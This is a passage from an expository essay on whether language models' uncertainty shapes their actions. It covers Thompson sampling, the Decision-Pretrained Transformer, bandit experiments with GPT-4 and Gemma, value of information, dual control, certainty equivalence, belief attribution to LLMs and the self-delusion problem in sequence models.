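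They supported the theory by training two types of network on a small artificial dataset built from hidden concepts. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability. The networks were also sensitive to the order of the examples, as large language models are. These results show that Bayesian inference over documents is a possible mechanism, but not how closely a model trained on the real internet follows it.

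### From forecast to action

Everything so far concerns forecasts. Now suppose the sequences contain actions as well.

A gambler faces two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out 60% of the time in every casino. Machine 2 pays out 90% of the time in generous casinos and 10% of the time in stingy ones. The gambler's posterior probability is 0.7 that the casino is stingy and 0.3 that it is generous. An expert who knew the casino's type would play machine 1 in a stingy casino and machine 2 in a generous one. A model that has learned to predict such experts therefore gives a probability of 0.7 to "machine 1" and 0.3 to "machine 2".

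If the gambler samples an action from this forecast, he is using Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true. The table shows how the results from machine 2 change the posterior. A Thompson sampler's chance of playing machine 2 next always equals the probability in the second column.

| Results from machine 2 so far | Probability that the casino is generous |
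|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Paid once | 79% |
| Paid twice | 97% |
| Failed once | 5% |
| Failed twice | 0.5% |

The exploration fades because the posterior narrows, so it needs no schedule or threshold. It fades gradually enough to allow for bad luck. After one failure, the gambler still tries machine 2 about one time in twenty.

By contrast, a gambler who always plays the machine with the higher expected payout chooses machine 1, because its 60% is higher than machine 2's 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%. Machine 1 pays the same in both kinds of casino, so the gambler learns nothing about the casino from playing it and never switches. Over a hundred plays, this gambler averages 60 payouts, while someone who knew which kind of casino they were in would average 69. A Thompson sampler's payout rate approaches that higher level as it learns.

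In the earlier quiz example, sampling between two answers only lost points. Sampling helps here because the gambler sees the result and can use it on the next play. Uncertainty therefore does more than change how often two fixed responses occur, since it leads to varied choices whose results narrow the range of later choices.

Thompson sampling still ignores some things that should matter, such as how many plays are left. On the last play, learning has no value, so the best choice is machine 1, with a 60% chance of a payout. A Thompson sampler still plays machine 2 three times in ten, which lowers its overall chance of a payout to 52%. Ortega and colleagues describe Thompson samplers as optimal under log loss but not Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it will learn along the way, and training one requires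 a reward function. They add that a Thompson sampler has to update on the results of its actions without treating the actions themselves as evidence about the casino.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained the second kind of agent. Their networks played two-armed bandits, which are problems with two slot machines of unknown payout, for 20 rounds at a time. The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the optimal policy. They had no separate rule for exploring when they ran, so this is good evidence that training can build the use of uncertainty into the network itself. But the networks were trained on reward rather than log loss, so someone still supplied the payoffs during training.

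*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that even an ideal, Bayes-optimal agent uses its uncertainty only to maximise expected return, and treats an unfamiliar situation as if its uncertainty were known. People often avoid gambles with unknown odds, but an agent trained to maximise average reward has no tendency to do so unless its designers change the training. The paper proposes ways to make that change.

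### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The clearest demonstration that predicting actions can produce exploration comes from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), with ordinary log loss to predict the best action in a hidden task from a record of someone's actions and rewards in that task. The model never received a reward, and no example showed it how to explore.

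In the main experiment, each task was a bandit with five arms. Each arm's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, with noise added to every pull. The records held up to 500 pulls, with arms chosen at random in varying proportions. After training, the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and gave it new bandits and an empty record. At each step they sampled an arm from the model's forecast of the best arm, pulled it and added the result to the record.

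With an empty record, any of the five arms could be the best, so an accurate forecast gives each about 20%, and sampling from it tries them all. As rewards arrive, the forecast concentrates on fewer arms. Over 200 test bandits, DPT did as well as Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible reward. Both algorithms were designed specifically to explore and are among the best methods known for the problem. DPT also performed well when the rewards were noisier or less noisy than in training.

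DPT could find better strategies than the ones in its training data. In another set of bandits, the arms' rewards shared a hidden structure, so one arm's result gave information about others. DPT was trained on records from a Thompson sampler that didn't use this structure, but it learned to exploit the structure and nearly matched an algorithm that was given it in advance.

The results also held in tasks with several steps. In one, called Dark Room, an agent had to find an invisible goal on a 10 × 10 grid and received a reward only while standing on it. The researchers tested DPT on 20 goals it had not seen in training. Given a record of random wandering that had earned an average total reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. With no record to start from, it found the goals faster than a method that trains a transformer to imitate another algorithm's learning history.

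Lee and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, DPT's actions have exactly the same distribution as those of posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. The proof's assumptions include that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, and that the actions in the records depend only on what the person or program acting had seen so far, not on private knowledge of the hidden task. When the researchers broke the second assumption by mixing expert play into the records, the model learned a different strategy. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places DPT within a more general scheme where a network learns to predict one algorithm's actions from records that another algorithm collected.

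DPT does not settle the dispute between the second and third positions, because the researchers used the same forecast in two ways. They sampled from it when the model had to explore, and took the most probable action when it had to make a single good choice from an existing record. The uncertainty was in the network both times, but only sampling turned it into exploration. A defender of the third position can fairly call the researchers' choice to sample a decision rule. One can reply that language models normally produce text by sampling, so it hardly counts as a mechanism built for the purpose.

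### What the training data must contain

The argument holds only if the training data contains either actions that suit the model's own state of knowledge or the best action for each hidden task. DPT had the second kind, since its targets came from someone who knew the answer.

A model can behave very differently depending on whether the people in its training data could see what it can't. In Johnson and colleagues' frozen lake experiment, the experts could see the unsafe ice. A model trained on their behaviour, but unable to see the unsafe ice, picks among their shortcuts at random, which is Thompson sampling. This works well in a casino, where a bad choice uses up one play and reveals something, but on the lake a bad choice ends the episode. Data from people who also couldn't see the unsafe ice would fix the problem, because they would walk around the lake, as the model should.

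So training a model on the best action for each hidden task is enough only where mistakes do little harm and provide useful information. Otherwise, the model needs examples from someone who knows as little as it does, or a reward for acting well given what it knows.

Ordinary text only partly meets the condition, because its hedges reflect the writers' uncertainty and experts mostly write after they have checked. It also seldom records a long series of small experiments and all their results, which is the kind of data DPT learned to explore from. If the second position is right, a general language model should therefore infer hidden tasks rather well and explore rather badly.

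### Are language models' forecasts Bayesian?

The first half of that prediction can be tested. Return to the coin that has landed heads once, so that the forecast of heads on the second toss is 0.68. Suppose nobody has seen the second toss. With probability 0.68 it is heads, and the forecast for the third toss becomes 0.765. With probability 0.32 it is tails, and the forecast becomes 0.5. These average to 0.68, so the forecast for the third toss should be the same as for the second. Imagining unseen data doesn't change a Bayesian forecaster's forecast on average, which statisticians call the martingale property.

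Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial, uses a language model to generate the other 50, and decides on that basis whether to continue. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecasts drift as it generates patients, and the company's decision depends on data the model made up.

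The researchers gave models a series of random results and let them continue it many times. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4. The researchers checked whether the continuations stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster. After 50 coin-like results, most models stayed within the range for 25 further results, although GPT-4 often did not. When the continuations ran to 100 results, the models left the range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version that used sentences describing patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

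In a further test, the researchers measured epistemic uncertainty directly by estimating the coin's bias from each continuation and checking how much the estimates varied. This variation should shrink at a known rate as the model sees more real tosses. It shrank at close to that rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses.

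Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. Their conclusion is convincing as a claim about exact inference, but the second position does not require exactness. Long continuations are also a harsh test because, as they note, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A forecaster that is roughly Bayesian over a few dozen steps is good enough to guide sensible exploration.

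On the coin tosses, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason, since only the two later models had it. That would fit the theory, because log loss rewards the posterior predictive and later training has a different objective. It would also mean that the models people use have lost some of the property the argument relies on.

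### Exploration by language models

The second half of the prediction concerns action. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play bandit games described in words. The main version had five buttons. One paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, and the model had 100 presses. The researchers varied whether the prompt included a hint to balance exploring against exploiting, whether it listed every past press or summarised the results for each button, and whether it allowed reasoning before the answer. With some prompts the model had to name a single button, and with others it had to give a probability for each button, which a program used to draw one.

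Total reward is too noisy to separate good strategies from bad ones in so few presses, so the researchers counted two kinds of failure. In the first, the model never presses the best button in the second half of the run, so it stops gathering the evidence that could correct it. In the second, it keeps pressing all the buttons about equally. The table compares some of GPT-4's results with those of three standard algorithms. The greedy algorithm always picks the button with the best average so far. The last column is the share of presses that went to the least-used button, scaled so that 1 means equal use.

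| Player | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half | Evenness of use |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, no sampling | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, with sampling | 40% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, hint only | 70% | 0.05 |
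| GPT-4, hint, summary and insistent request to reason | 0% | 0.33 |

Each GPT-4 row comes from only ten runs, so a gap of ten percentage points reflects a single run. The broad pattern is still clear, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same failure in more than 60% of 20 longer runs, each of 500 presses.

If GPT-4's distribution over buttons had tracked its uncertainty about them, sampling from it should have produced something like Thompson sampling. But sampling made little difference, so the distribution must already have been concentrated on one button for long stretches. When the researchers asked for probabilities, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and spread its choices too widely. The spread didn't shrink as evidence accumulated, even in longer runs.

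In the most informative row, the prompt gave GPT-4 only a summary of the number of presses and the average payout for each button, which is all the evidence a Bayesian would need. GPT-4 chose the button with the best average 99% of the time. A button with a poor average after two presses is much more worth trying again than one with the same average after forty, but this difference had almost no effect on GPT-4's choices.

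Only the last configuration succeeded. In 40 further runs of 200 presses, it failed 3% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead of the summary. This result can be read as support for either side. GPT-4 could evidently use evidence to guide its exploration, but it did so reliably only when the prompt told it to explore and another program did the counting, which looks a lot like a decision rule supplied from outside.

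Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined the failure more closely in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They gave the models 50 steps on each of 64 ten-armed bandits. When allowed to reason first, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten steps, then settled on the best arm they had found. With 20 arms, even the largest models left more than half untried.

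The researchers also gave the models histories in which one action appeared repeatedly, and recorded how their predictions of the next action changed. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, and the entropy of its choices fell as the repetitions increased. It became more certain of the next action without more reason to think the action was good. The largest model chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, though it was still greedy.

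Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit of repetition comes from pretraining, and the Bayesian account of pretraining would explain why. A model that predicts documents has to infer what the writer is doing. If the document shows someone pressing the green button forty times in a row, the best forecast is that they will press it again. That inference is sound, and the model can be averaging over hypotheses just as the theory describes, but the hypotheses are about what the person will do, not about which button gives the most reward.

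The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the greedy action. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payouts their own reasoning led to. The models explored more and the gap between reasoning and choice narrowed, although their strategies were still not optimal. We would expect this improvement from the condition on training data, because a reward for results depends on what the model itself knew when it acted. It is also consistent with Mikulik and colleagues' finding that much smaller networks learned to explore almost perfectly from reward.

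All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates may be a poor guide to current systems, which have had far more training of this last kind. But exploration was still an active research problem in 2026. *DORA Explorer* (2026) proposes a way to improve it without training. According to the subtitle of *Semantic Bandits* (2026), exploration in context "is Biased by Semantic Priors", meaning by what the words in the prompt already mean to the model. If so, the name on a button can sway a choice that should depend only on how often the button has been pressed and how often it gave a reward.

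## The case that uncertainty acts only through a decision rule

GPT-4 explored reliably only when the prompt told it to explore and another program kept count of the results. People who hold the third position would expect this, because they think a probability gives no reason to choose one action over another until someone supplies the possible actions and a payoff for each action in each state of the world. A 70% chance of rain might lead a commuter to carry an umbrella, a gardener to put away the hose, and someone staying indoors all day to do nothing.

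### How payoffs turn a forecast into a choice

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. For an action a, this is

Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability of each state and u(a, s) is what the action pays in that state. The probabilities serve only as weights on the payoffs. If one action pays better than the alternatives in every state, the rule selects it at any probabilities and the forecast has no effect.

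*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and defines uncertainty as the loss people should expect, by their own beliefs, after taking the best action available. If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the action is to announce a distribution under log loss, the expected loss is the entropy. On this definition, two people with the same forecast can be uncertain to different degrees. If the forecast is between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius, a farmer who fears only frost expects no loss, while a power company that has to predict demand may expect a large one.

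### The threshold for answering

Suppose a quiz awards 1 point for a right answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. A model whose answer is right with probability c can expect c − λ(1 − c) points from answering. This is zero or more when c(1 + λ) ≥ λ, so the model should answer when

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The table applies the rule to a model that is 70% confident.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Expected score from answering at 0.7 | Best action at 0.7 |
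|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

The model has the same information in the first row as in the last. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold falls to zero and the best policy is to guess every time, however uncertain the model's prediction is.

The formula also suggests a test for whether a model is following a decision rule or a learned habit. A model that has only learned to copy people's hedges has a threshold set by those people's payoffs. If a model instead has a rule that responds to payoffs, telling it that λ is larger should make it abstain on questions it previously answered, even though its confidence hasn't changed. Researchers have since run this test on language models.

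A model with such a rule can still lose points through overconfidence. If its confidence is 0.85 but it is right only 70% of the time, it will answer at λ = 4, because the expected gain calculated from its confidence is 0.25 points per question. It will actually lose an average of 0.5 points per question.

### When to look something up

A third action could let the model look up the answer in a source that is always right, for a deduction of 0.3 points. Looking up then earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points whatever the model's confidence, c. With λ = 4, answering earns 5c − 4 points on average, which exceeds 0.7 only when c is above 0.94. At a confidence of 0.7, answering earns −0.5 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should look up the answer. Abstaining was the best choice at every confidence below 0.8, but it no longer is at any confidence, because looking up always earns more.

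The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before acting. For the perfect lookup, before subtracting its price, it equals

1 − max(0, 5c − 4).

The expected gain from knowing the answer is 1 point for any confidence up to 0.8, 0.5 points at 0.9 and 0.05 points at 0.99. If loss is the shortfall from a perfect score, this gain is also the model's uncertainty as defined in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Models with confidences of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally uncertain by this measure, because both would abstain and would gain a full point from knowing the answer.

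The general result is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises it, Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. The proof compares choosing after seeing a result e with choosing now:

Σ P(e) × maxₐ U(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) × U(a | e).

Here U(a | e) is the expected payoff of action a given the result e, and both sums run over the possible results. The left side can't be smaller than the right, because someone who has seen the result can still do whatever they would have done without it. The left side is larger only if some possible result would make them do something else.

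Under this last condition, information can reduce uncertainty without being worth having. Suppose a hint will move the model's confidence from 0.7 to either 0.65 or 0.75, with equal chances. At λ = 4 the model abstains either way, so the hint adds nothing to its expected score. A better hint might move its confidence to 0.5 or 0.9, again with equal chances. At 0.9 the model would answer, with an expected score of 0.5 points, so the hint is worth 0.25 points on average. The perfect lookup deducts 0.3 points, and at the same deduction this hint would lower the model's expected score.

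Torsell finds an early version of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Ramsey (1990) proves the same result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that was still unpublished when he died in 1930.

The theorem has exceptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false". The proof assumes that gathering evidence doesn't itself change the outcome. A buyer who demands to see a seller's accounts may spoil the deal, even if the accounts are free to read. The proof also requires precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a confidence somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Neither exception matters much for a model deciding whether to open a reference book, but the first could matter for an agent whose questions annoy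 the person it works for.

### Actions that also inform

A lookup only provides information. Many other actions produce a payoff and information at once, as when a doctor prescribes a drug and sees how the patient responds. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called the problem of choosing such actions dual control. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) define an action as having a dual effect if it changes the state of the system and can also affect how well the controller estimates that state.

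Suppose a room is one degree too cold, and the only control is an unlabelled dial. Turning the dial by u warms the room by b × u degrees, plus a random disturbance. The controller's best estimate of b is 1, with variance σ², so the dial might be much stronger than expected or cool the room.

One approach is to treat the estimate as if it were the truth and turn the dial by 1. Engineers call this certainty-equivalent control. Another is to minimise the expected squared error, which is

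(1 − u)² + σ²u²,

plus a constant for the disturbance. The minimum is at u = 1/(1 + σ²). When σ² is 1, the controller turns the dial by a half, and when σ² is 99, by a hundredth. Engineers call this cautious control, and for a single step it is the best policy.

Over several steps, caution can prevent learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) gives the formula for the controller's uncertainty after it sees the result. If the disturbance has a variance of 1, a turn of a hundredth lowers σ² only from 99 to about 98, because the disturbance hides the effect of such a small turn. The controller therefore remains too uncertain to act, which control engineers call the turn-off phenomenon.

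Bar-Shalom and Tse compared several rules on a two-step problem in which a constant force pushes a system away from its target and the effect of the controller's input is uncertain. They ran 10,000 simulations for each rule. The table gives the first input and the average cost in two of their cases, which differ only in the initial estimate of that effect.

| Rule | Estimated effect −0.5 | Estimated effect 0 |
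|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | Input 5.30, cost 17.18 | Input 0, cost 24.10 |
| Cautious | Input 2.69, cost 12.53 | Input 0, cost 24.10 |
| Best found by search | Input 2.46, cost 12.50 | Input 1.67, cost 17.60 |

The uncertainty about the input's effect is the same in both columns, but it changes the best action in opposite directions. In the first column, it cuts the input by more than half. In the second, the estimated effect is zero, so the simpler rules apply no input and produce no information about the effect. The best policy applies an input anyway to reveal which way the system moves, and this lowers the cost by 27%.

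In six of the seven cases, all but the second column, caution outweighed probing, and the cautious rule usually came close to the best policy. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since any input large enough to be useful also reveals something about its effect. A system that never experiments on purpose may therefore be making good use of its uncertainty.

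### Planning over beliefs

To choose such actions optimally, an agent has to plan over its beliefs as well as the world. Klenske and Hennig trace this idea to Feldbaum. They combine the physical state and the unknown parameters into one larger state, so that an action's effect on the system includes its effect on the controller's future beliefs. Reinforcement learning researchers call a similar construction, in which the state includes the agent's posterior, a Bayes-adaptive decision process.

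The gambler with two slot machines thinks there is a 30% chance that the casino is generous. With one play left, machine 1 is the better choice because its chance of winning is 60%, compared with 34% for machine 2.

With two plays left, playing machine 1 twice earns 1.2 payouts on average. Suppose the gambler tries machine 2 first. If it pays, the chance that the casino is generous rises to 79%, and machine 2 has a 74% chance of paying again. If it fails, the gambler switches to machine 1. The expected total is 0.34 + 0.34 × 0.74 + 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.99, so machine 1 is still the better first choice. The same calculation for longer games, working back from the last play, shows that machine 1 remains the better first choice with up to five plays left, and that machine 2 is better with six or more.

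The gambler's belief about the casino is 30% throughout. Whether the uncertainty is worth resolving depends on how many plays are left, and the forecast doesn't include that number.

Klenske and Hennig report that this kind of planning, called optimal dual control, is practically unsolvable in most cases, and that even a two-step version of the dial problem has no exact formula for the best first action. If only systems that plan optimally over their beliefs count as acting on their uncertainty, then nearly all engineered controllers are excluded, and presumably people are too.

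Training on reward can build part of the decision rule into a network before it runs, as it did for Mikulik and colleagues' bandit-playing networks. Defenders of the third position can accept this result if they claim that payoffs have to enter at some stage, which is more plausible than claiming that every system needs an explicit rule when it runs.

### When an ideal agent's uncertainty changes nothing

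Even an agent with well-defined payoffs may take the same action at every level of uncertainty. Suppose the dial in the cold room has a label, so the controller knows that a turn of u warms the room by u degrees. The thermometer is unreliable, however, and the controller estimates that the room is m degrees too cold, with variance v. The random disturbance has variance s². The expected squared error after a turn is

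(m − u)² + v + s².

The best turn is u = m, whatever v and s² are. With the unlabelled dial, the uncertainty added σ²u² to the loss, which grew with the size of the turn and so made the best turn smaller. Here the uncertainty adds the same amount to the loss for every turn, so it doesn't affect which turn is best. This is true of both the epistemic uncertainty about the temperature and the aleatoric uncertainty from the random disturbance.

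Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved the general result, called certainty equivalence, in the 1950s. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic losses, the best policy is to forecast the unknown quantities and then act as if the forecasts were certain. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically. In its example, a quantity y keeps 90% of its value from one period to the next and receives random shocks, and the loss function penalizes both the deviation and the correction. By the lecture's formulas, the best correction is about 0.52 times y whether the shocks have a standard deviation of 0 or 3, even though the long-run loss they add rises from 0 to about 250.

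The result holds only under strict conditions. It fails, for example, if a cold room could burst the pipes while a warm one would only be stuffy, because the controller should then aim above the target, and further above it the more uncertain the temperature reading is. Over several steps, the controller's actions also must not affect how uncertain its later estimates are. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) describe the classical form of this condition, which requires the distribution of the estimation error to be independent of past actions. Researchers are still working out exactly how this condition relates to certainty equivalence. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found a subtle error in an influential 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse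 about when the two coincide.

Doubt about the model itself can affect actions by changing the forecasts. In Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, a decision-maker wants a rule that will still work well if the model is somewhat wrong. Allowing for that error changes the forecasts but not the optimisation step, which turns forecasts into actions.

Certainty equivalence complicates the test of changing a system's uncertainty and watching whether its actions change. In the room with the labelled dial, even an ideal controller would fail this test. If the payoffs give a system no reason to respond to its uncertainty, failing the test doesn't show that the system ignores it. The remedy is to offer the system another action, such as buying protection from shocks. In QuantEcon's example, shocks with a standard deviation of 1 add about 28 to the cost, so a controller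 should pay up to that amount for protection, and less when the shocks are smaller.

### Belief as a guide to action

For some philosophers, the link between probability and action is part of what a degree of belief is. In the essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by its effect on what the believer is prepared to do. One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who could be asked. The further the traveller would walk to ask, the less sure he is. If arriving at the right place is worth r, arriving at the wrong one is worth w, and the longest walk he would accept costs f, then his degree of belief is

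1 − f/(r − w).

Ramsey used payoffs and behaviour to work out how confident someone is. This reverses the lookup problem, where decision theorists use payoffs and confidence to work out what someone should do. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and looking up the answer subtracts 0.3, looking up stops being worthwhile at a confidence of 0.94.

On Ramsey's account, a number that could never affect what a system does is not a degree of belief, however well it matches observed frequencies. The spread of a language model's outputs might be such a number. To find out, we would need a test like Ramsey's, which measures a traveller's confidence in his route by how far he would walk to ask for directions.

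Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that betting can reveal a language model's beliefs. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar if a claim turns out to be true, but a model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. The two also thought the models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because the models did no long-term planning. Agents that work through long tasks with tools now provide more behaviour to study, but researchers still have to guess what a model's choices are meant to achieve, whereas they can assume that a person wants money.

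Researchers can, however, inspect and alter a model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and set four standards for calling it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The standard of use requires that the model tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when determining its output. Accuracy alone is a weak standard. Researchers had trained a probe, a small separate network, to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had been detecting something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

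A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the representation and observing the output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher then shifts the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

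But this inference works only if the model is trying to keep the person dry. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, yet would behave quite differently. A belief doesn't imply any particular output unless we also know the system's aim. Likewise, in decision theory, probabilities don't determine an action without payoffs.

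Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, take credences (degrees of belief) to be mental states that cause behaviour in combination with utilities. They find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. If a probe can use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones better than chance, the activations contain information about truth. But that information could come from desires that happen to correlate with the truth, rather than from beliefs. Even a belief-like representation might mark statements only as true or false, without degrees.

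Keeling and Street also question whether output probabilities measure credences at all. One of their reasons is temperature, a user-chosen setting that makes a model's sampling more or less varied. At a temperature of T, sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at the usual setting of 1, it will pick A about 69% of the time at 0.5 and about 55% of the time at 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so it presumably doesn't change anything the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training may be a natural reference point, but they find no account of why the probabilities should track credences even at that temperature. On the third position, temperature is a small decision rule, chosen by someone outside the model, that changes the policy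 but not the uncertainty.

### Available but not used

A belief can be real without affecting anything at the moment. Someone who is sure it will rain may stay in all day and never touch an umbrella. Ramsey anticipated this objection to his account, writing that a belief need only be such that it would lead to action in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. Herrmann and Levinstein's definition allows for similar cases, because it requires only that a model "tend to" use the representation.

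The controller with the labelled dial doesn't use its estimate of its own error to decide how far to turn the dial, but it could use the same estimate to decide whether to buy a better thermometer. Similarly, a language model might represent its doubt about a date but state the date without qualification because the prompt allows only a bare answer. If the prompt allowed it to abstain, the model might use that doubt to decide whether to answer. A single unqualified answer therefore can't show that the model's uncertainty never affects what it does.

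The reply holds only if the model itself can use the representation. If later layers would respond to the doubt in some other situation, the model has the disposition that Ramsey described. If only an engineer's probe can detect the doubt, the engineer can add a threshold to the probe and build a system that abstains when it should, but then the whole system acts on the uncertainty, not the model alone.

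## Whether a model may treat its own outputs as evidence

A language model's input includes the text it has already written, so its own words, even those it picked by chance, can change its later predictions. Using that text as evidence is sound when the model has worked out a sum and uses the result in the next line, but it is an error when the model has only guessed and then treats the guess as certain.

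### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many rounds, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

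Call the prize's location θ, the opened box a and its contents o. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Then the expert opens box 1. An expert does this with probability 1 if the prize is in box 1 and with probability 0 if it is in box 2, so Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The model predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

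Now the model plays the game itself. It can't see where the prize is, so it samples a box from its forecast of the expert's choice and gets box 1. If it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it makes the same calculation and predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain of box 2 if it had picked that one. But it has observed nothing about where the prize is, and half the time it will find the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

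The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, written do(a), which means that someone set the action from outside instead of leaving it to the expert. The pick then says nothing about where the prize is, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, and the forecast is

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Once the box is open, the model can learn from what is inside. The two ways of updating on a pick and its result are

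P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to sum to one. The factor that drops out is P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would take this action. It has no place in the model's own game because nobody who knew θ chose the box.

### Seeing and doing

The same distinction applies outside language models. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Suppose the year is half dry and half wet, and the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry days and 20% of wet ones. A passer-by who sees it running should raise the probability that it is the dry season from 50% to 80%. A farmer who turns it on herself can still predict its effects, such as slippery pavement, but learns nothing about its usual cause, the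 season.

In the game with the boxes, the delusion ends when the box is opened, but it can last much longer when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table shows how a single play of a machine changes the odds that it, rather than any given rival, is the best.

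| Result of the play | Counting the play as evidence | Treating the play as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Odds × 18 | Odds × 3 |
| No payout | Odds × 2 | Odds × 1/3 |

The columns differ by a factor of six because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if that machine is the best. A model that counts its own plays as evidence therefore becomes more confident that a machine is the best after playing it and losing. As long as the model keeps playing that machine, no run of losses will lower its confidence.

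In two of the three runs in which the model counted its plays as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine. In one of those, it played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and collected five payouts. When it treated its plays as interventions, which makes it a Thompson sampler, it was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs. Three runs would prove little by themselves, but the arithmetic in the table explains the results.

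### Guessing an author's name

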